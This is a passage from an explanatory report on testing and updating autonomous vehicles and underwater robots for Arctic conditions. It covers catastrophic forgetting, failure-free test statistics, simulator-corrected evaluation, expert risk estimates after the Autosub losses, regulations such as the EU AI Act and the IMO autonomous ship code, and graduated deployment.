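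Different quantities may also need to be updated at different intervals, even in the same water. In an experiment north of Alaska in 2016–17, Worcester and Ballard report, travel times varied about a tenth as much as is typical over similar distances at middle latitudes, but the loss of signal strength varied greatly over the year. A sound speed profile might therefore still be useful for estimating long distances when predictions of whether a signal will arrive are out of date. Over short distances, however, the lens varies enough that Bhatt's team built its method around changing the profile.

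### What an update can break

Retraining can improve a policy in new conditions but make it worse in old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a neural network uses the same parameters for many conditions. If the latest training data contain only snow, retraining adjusts those parameters to reduce the error on snow, even if the vehicle can no longer drive well on gravel.

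A fitted simulator can have the same problem. If the developers replace the 5% slip fitted on gravel with the 28% fitted on snow, the simulated vehicle advances 72 metres on gravel for every 95 the real one covers.

The simplest remedy is to keep some old recordings and mix them into each round of training. If storage or confidentiality rules this out, developers can penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most before:

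$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new data, and $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the earlier value of parameter $i$. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how strongly the old predictions depended on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

Neither remedy is enough if the model doesn't distinguish between the conditions. With only one slip value for all surfaces, the penalty would produce a compromise between 5% and 28% that is wrong for both surfaces. The model also needs either an input that identifies the surface, such as recent wheel slip, or a separate slip value for each season.

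When a lasting trend makes some conditions rare, giving less weight to data from those conditions is safer than deleting it. Deletion can be reasonable for a vehicle that works in one area. But a robot sent north of Greenland and the Canadian islands, where the remaining old ice is concentrated, would still need data on that ice. The cold Alaskan winter of 2026 is also a reason to keep recordings of severe cold.

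An update also makes some test evidence obsolete. Road tests of the old policy reveal little about a retrained one, although tests of parts that the update did not touch, such as the brakes, remain valid. To compare the two policies, developers should run both in the new simulator, because a difference in scores can otherwise come from the change in simulator. Suppose the old policy succeeded in 95% of runs in the old simulator but succeeds in only 84% in the new one. If the new policy succeeds in 91% of runs in the new simulator, the update has helped.

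### When to measure instead of updating the model

Measuring a quantity live is usually better than updating the model if the quantity changes faster than developers can finish an update, the machine can measure it in time, and the existing model accepts it as an input. Sound speed in the Beaufort Sea meets all three conditions, as does a drone's battery voltage if the software uses it to calculate the remaining range.

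Measurements are also much easier to send than a policy. An acoustic link carrying 1,000 bits per second could send twenty sound speeds, at 16 bits each, in about a third of a second. A policy with a million parameters at the same precision would take almost four and a half hours. Better links through the ice would help a remote vehicle more than a faster training computer would. Shephard's *Unsettled waters in the North* reports that a modem sent data through about 1.1 metres of sea ice in a trial linked to the US Navy's 2026 ice camp.

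Vehicles may eventually need less help from people on the ice. In *Vehicle autonomy under the Arctic ice*, Viquez tested improved distance estimates on data from the March 2020 deployment and proposed onboard neural networks that would let a vehicle infer the surrounding acoustic conditions.

A measurement can't fix a simulator that lacks the relevant physics, such as one that treats snow as rigid ground. Developers have to change the equations and retrain the system. A measurement also doesn't help if it comes too late, as when a vehicle detects thin ice only by driving onto it.

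If developers cannot measure a changing quantity in time or predict it well, they can have the machine plan for a range of values. *Stochastic Guidance of Buoyancy Controlled Vehicles under Ice Shelves using Ocean Currents* (2024) takes this approach for vehicles that control only their depth and drift with the currents under an Antarctic ice shelf. Because a map of the currents may be inaccurate or outdated, the planner uses a distribution of possible currents and treats the vehicle's position as uncertain. In simulation, up to 88.8% of the vehicles reached their target zone, a third more than with the best earlier method. That result still depends on the real currents falling within the distribution, which came from model data and can also go out of date.

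## How much evidence is needed before trusting a system in new conditions

Trust in a system is warranted when it is proportional to the evidence from the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose a supply vehicle has made 10,000 trips on dry gravel and five on snow, all without a failure. Its owners have good reason to trust it on gravel but almost none to trust it on snow, because a vehicle that fails on 45% of its snowy trips would still complete five in a row about one time in 20.

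### The failure-free test rule

The same reasoning shows how many trips would be enough. If a system fails on each run with probability $p$, and the outcome of one run doesn't affect another, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Developers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ need enough runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

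The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. Showing a death rate below one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, would take about 300 million miles without a death.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit, since that probability also depends on what the developers knew beforehand.

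Good systems often fail this test too. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Developers can allow for one failure by planning 473 runs from the start. If they plan 299 and add another 174 only after seeing a failure, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The rule also requires independent runs. Suppose a crew makes ten runs a night for 30 nights, and each night's snow makes all ten succeed or all ten fail. The crew then has only 30 independent results from its 300 runs. Even if every run succeeds, the crew can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such correlation and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered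 ones.

### A grid of 80 conditions

If the vehicle has to work in five types of weather, at four light levels and on four surfaces, there are 80 combinations, or cells, to test. At 299 runs per cell, that is 23,920 runs. A crew doing ten runs a day would need 2,392 field days, whereas the Quebec forest team needed 35 for its whole year of recordings. A vehicle with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail about 24 times during these tests, with at least one failure in about 21 of the 80 cells.

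Developers can avoid the grid by testing only the overall failure rate, with 299 runs drawn at random from the expected mix of conditions. This assumes that they know the mix and that only the average matters. A cell that makes up 1% of the vehicle's use would get about three runs. If the vehicle failed half the time in that cell and never elsewhere, its overall failure rate would be 0.5%, and it would pass the test 22% of the time.

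Another shortcut is to count each run as evidence about several cells, for example by assuming that weather, light and surface each multiply the odds of failure by a fixed factor. This leaves 11 numbers to estimate instead of 80. If the odds are 1 to 200 on gravel on a clear day, and darkness and snowfall each double them, the model predicts 1 to 50 for a snowy night. But headlights light up falling flakes only in the dark, so the true risk on a snowy night could be far higher. Developers would not detect this without testing on some snowy nights.

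*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination of camera position, table height and object position to test, with a limit of 100 real trials. This works to the extent that results in tested settings predict results in untested ones.

Combinatorial testing covers every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. The grid contains 56 pairs: 20 of weather and light, 20 of weather and surface, and 16 of light and surface. The following plan covers them all with 20 cells by assigning one surface to each combination of weather and light.

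| Weather | Daylight | Low sun | Twilight | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Gravel | Packed snow | Deep snow | Ice |
| Fog | Packed snow | Deep snow | Ice | Gravel |
| Rain | Deep snow | Ice | Gravel | Packed snow |
| Falling snow | Ice | Gravel | Packed snow | Deep snow |
| Blowing snow | Deep snow | Gravel | Ice | Packed snow |

With 299 runs in each cell, the total falls to 5,980 runs. The plan assumes that no failure requires three particular conditions at once. It never combines ice, blowing snow and darkness, for example, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

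Evidence from before the test can also reduce the number of runs. In Bayesian inference, developers begin with a probability for each possible failure rate and update it with the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a conservative version that requires only a partial starting belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The method then assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit this belief. In the simplest case, after $n$ runs without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

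$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the starting confidence that the rate is no higher than a lower value $\varepsilon$. With $\theta=0.8$, $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and $p=1\%$, developers reach 95% confidence after 173 runs instead of 299. With $\theta=0.5$, they need 326, more than under the ordinary rule.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a relatively high starting confidence could make the amount of road testing needed feasible. But that confidence has to apply to the conditions the vehicle will face. Developers who are 80% sure of a vehicle based on its summer record have no basis for using the same figure on ice.

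### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated runs cost little, but their average score includes the simulator's errors. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that corrects a large number of predictions with a small number of real measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. They simulate a policy in many situations and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate of the average real score is

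$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average score in $N$ situations that are only simulated. The second is the average difference between the real score $Y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ in $n$ situations tested both ways.

Suppose a vehicle completes 90% of 2,000 simulated winter trips. It attempts another 50 trips both in simulation and in reality, and completes 88% of the simulated trips and 70% of the real ones. The correction is −18 points, so the estimated real-world completion rate is 72%.

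With many simulated runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. The method therefore gives a more precise estimate than real runs alone only if the difference $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5. This correlation is measured across individual situations, so a simulator that ranks policies correctly by their average scores may still fall short of it.

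Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired tests at a time.

| Policy | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the single-task policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. For the general-purpose policy with four starting positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations. The extra simulations help estimate average performance, but a 16-point interval is far too wide to show a failure rate below 1%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for delicate robot-arm tasks, with simulated scenes built by Gaussian splatting.

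The real runs have to come from the target conditions because the correction only measures the simulator's error where those runs took place. Suppose the simulator overestimates success by 2 percentage points on summer gravel and by 18 on snow, where it predicts 90%. Developers who made all their real runs on gravel would correct the snow prediction to 88%, when the right answer is 72%. Adding simulated runs would only narrow the interval around 88%.

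Testers also have to choose at random which situations to test in the real world. A crew that stays indoors during blizzards misses the real runs where the simulator is probably least accurate. Badithela and colleagues' experiment met the conditions only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a public library rather than the same collection as the real ones.

### How operators estimated the risk under ice

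The operators of under-ice robots could not make hundreds of test runs, since they could lose the vehicle in a single failure. In 2005 the British robot Autosub2 became trapped beneath the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf, after one successful mission there. *The ice pack may shut the door in our face* (Fazackerley, 2005) reports that 200 metres of ice stopped the £1.5 million robot from floating to the surface. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* says that a beacon gave the team the robot's exact position, but they had no way to recover it.

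*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concluded that a technical failure caused the loss. The board of inquiry could not examine the robot, so it estimated probabilities. It considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put the chance that the fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52%, in maintenance at 25%, in design at 14%, and from external factors at only 1%. The board also called the lack of any formal procedure for assessing technical risk a major management weakness.

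If the board was right, the ice probably turned the fault into a loss rather than causing it. In open water, the same fault might have ended with the robot floating beside its ship. A robot's fault record from easier waters can therefore be useful under ice, as long as someone can estimate how each fault would have ended there.

Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, did this for the successor, Autosub3. They gave eight experts a list of the 63 faults and incidents in its history and asked for the probability that each would lead to the loss of the vehicle. They then combined the answers with the distance at which each fault had occurred. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* gives the formula for the probability of surviving to distance $r$:

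$$\hat S(r)=\prod_{r_i<r}\left(1-\frac{P(e_i)}{n_i}\right)$$

$P(e_i)$ is the probability experts assigned to fault $e_i$, which occurred at distance $r_i$, causing a loss. $n_i$ is the number of recorded events at that distance or farther, counting the end of a fault-free mission as an event with no chance of loss.

In a made-up example, one fault occurs at 20 km and another at 50 km. Ten events occur at 20 km or farther, and four of those at 50 km or farther. If the experts give the two faults a 20% and a 50% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, the probability of surviving beyond 50 km is $0.98\times0.875$, or 86%. If they give the same faults a 1% and a 2% chance of causing a loss in open water, the probability is 99%.

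Autosub3's operators used the method when deciding whether to send it under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009 and again in 2013. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* later extended the estimates to different kinds of sea ice. It starts from a reference case with 50% ice cover, ice 0.3 to 2 metres thick and a support ship that can break 2-metre ice. A network of conditional probabilities adjusts the risk for other ice and other ships. The risk estimate moves towards the open-water estimate for thin, scattered ice and towards the ice-shelf estimate for old, closely packed ice. According to the paper, the reference case has to be close enough to the new situation to be meaningful.

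Experts making these estimates tend to give too much weight to events that come easily to mind, and to stay close to the first figure they consider. On some Autosub3 faults, the experts split into optimists and pessimists. If half say 5% and half say 60%, the average is 32.5%, which none of them believes. Brito and Dawson (2020) note that researchers had not examined how reliably experts judge whether a corrective action will prevent a fault's consequences, although operators in extreme environments depend heavily on such judgements.

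The method also covers only faults that have already occurred, so the estimate leaves out any new kind of fault that extreme cold might cause. It assumes that known faults are as frequent under ice as elsewhere.

A few missions can't show whether the estimates were right, because a robot with a 10% risk of loss per mission has a 53% chance of returning from six in a row. The University of Gothenburg's robot Ran became the first to explore beneath the Thwaites Glacier in 2019 but disappeared on its second expedition there, according to The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*. Expert estimates are still better than none, because operators who use them have to say which faults worry them and how much risk they will accept.

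### What official rules require

Official rules increasingly call for representative data and retesting after changes, but they generally let developers and authorities decide how much evidence is enough.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system, so a developer selling such a system for northern Finland could not rely on data from Spain alone. The EU has postponed these rules through amendments to which the Council gave final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists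 as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly gave more time and left in place demands on high-risk systems that Raposo considers excessive.

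Article 10 will also have less direct effect on Arctic vehicles than its wording suggests. As adopted in 2024, the Act left cars, civil aircraft and marine equipment mainly to their own sectors' laws, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

In its machine-learning guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the operational design domain and check that their data cover it, as Stefani and colleagues did. The agency's 2024 concept paper is not binding, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

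In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The code defines validation as testing that shows a ship is safe in real operation, including in abnormal and adverse conditions. It calls for a new survey after major modifications, which can include software updates that may affect a system's stability or security. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to operate in. This is hard when unfamiliar conditions resemble familiar ones. The applicant and the ship's flag state agree on the criteria for approval, using the safety of a conventional ship as the benchmark.

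The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and will be voluntary for at least two years, according to IMO (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* sets a target of 2030 for adopting a mandatory code, which would enter into force in 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended in its operational environment. It also requires further testing after changes to the system, including those that result from machine learning. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it does not apply to an unarmed supply drone.

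### Arguments for and against graduated deployment

Graduated deployment means putting a system to work before the evidence is complete and expanding its use as its record grows. A supply vehicle might begin on packed snow in daylight with a driver on board. Its operators could then remove the driver, and later allow trips at dusk, in snowfall and finally in the dark.

The main argument for deploying a system in stages is that it provides data developers can't get otherwise. Few developers could pay for 23,920 test runs, but a fleet that delivers supplies every day could eventually complete that many. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a similar debate about civil aviation in the 1990s, when critics pointed out that nobody could afford enough test operation to demonstrate the required level of safety. It cites Bishop and colleagues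 on "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation so far justifies the next stage. They consider the practice inevitable and propose a conservative Bayesian method to limit the risk.

The IMO code allows a form of this. Authorities can issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area before full-scale trials, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the authorities have accepted any simulation results. The ship should have extra safeguards during the trials.

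IMO is taking a similar approach to the rules themselves, with an "experience-building phase" to collect operational data before the code becomes mandatory. However, its committee ran out of time at the May 2026 meeting to discuss how this phase would work, and DNV's *IMO MSC 111* notes that the mandatory code does not have to wait for the phase to finish.

The main argument against graduated deployment is that it exposes people and equipment to unmeasured risks. Snowmobile drivers on the same track have not agreed to take part in a test, and rescue in the Arctic can take many hours. IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* call for reasonable steps to inform third parties whom a trial may affect, but informing them doesn't make a vehicle less likely to slide.

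The risk grows with each expansion. Suppose developers have no earlier evidence and consider every failure rate equally likely. After $n$ runs without a failure, the probability that the next $m$ also succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 299 successful runs, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 299. To keep that chance at 10%, the next stage could have only 33 runs. Good evidence from similar conditions would allow larger stages. Small stages give developers a chance to stop and correct a problem before many more vehicles encounter it, though they don't make each run safer.

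A good record in one stage may also be weak evidence about the next. A vehicle with 299 successful trips in daylight has no record in the dark, so its operators should change one condition at a time and bring back the driver for each new one. Some failures also yield little information. The inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 never established the cause because the robot stayed under the ice. To learn from failures, operators need to send or store the data somewhere that will survive the loss of the machine.

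Developers can collect some of the missing data without giving the system control. In "shadow mode", a person drives while the software processes the sensor data and records what it would have done. This shows whether it detects the road in a snowstorm, but not how the vehicle would have moved if the software had been steering.

Graduated deployment is easiest to justify for a slow cargo vehicle on a closed track, where a failure damages only the machine and its load, and much harder to justify among people who cannot avoid the vehicle. Supervision can reduce the danger. With a failure rate of 1%, 50 trips produce an average of 0.5 failures, and a driver who prevents harm in nine out of ten failures reduces the average number of harmful ones to 0.05. But on sea ice, a driver on board would also be in danger if the ice broke, so remote supervision may be safer if the communications link is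 reliable.
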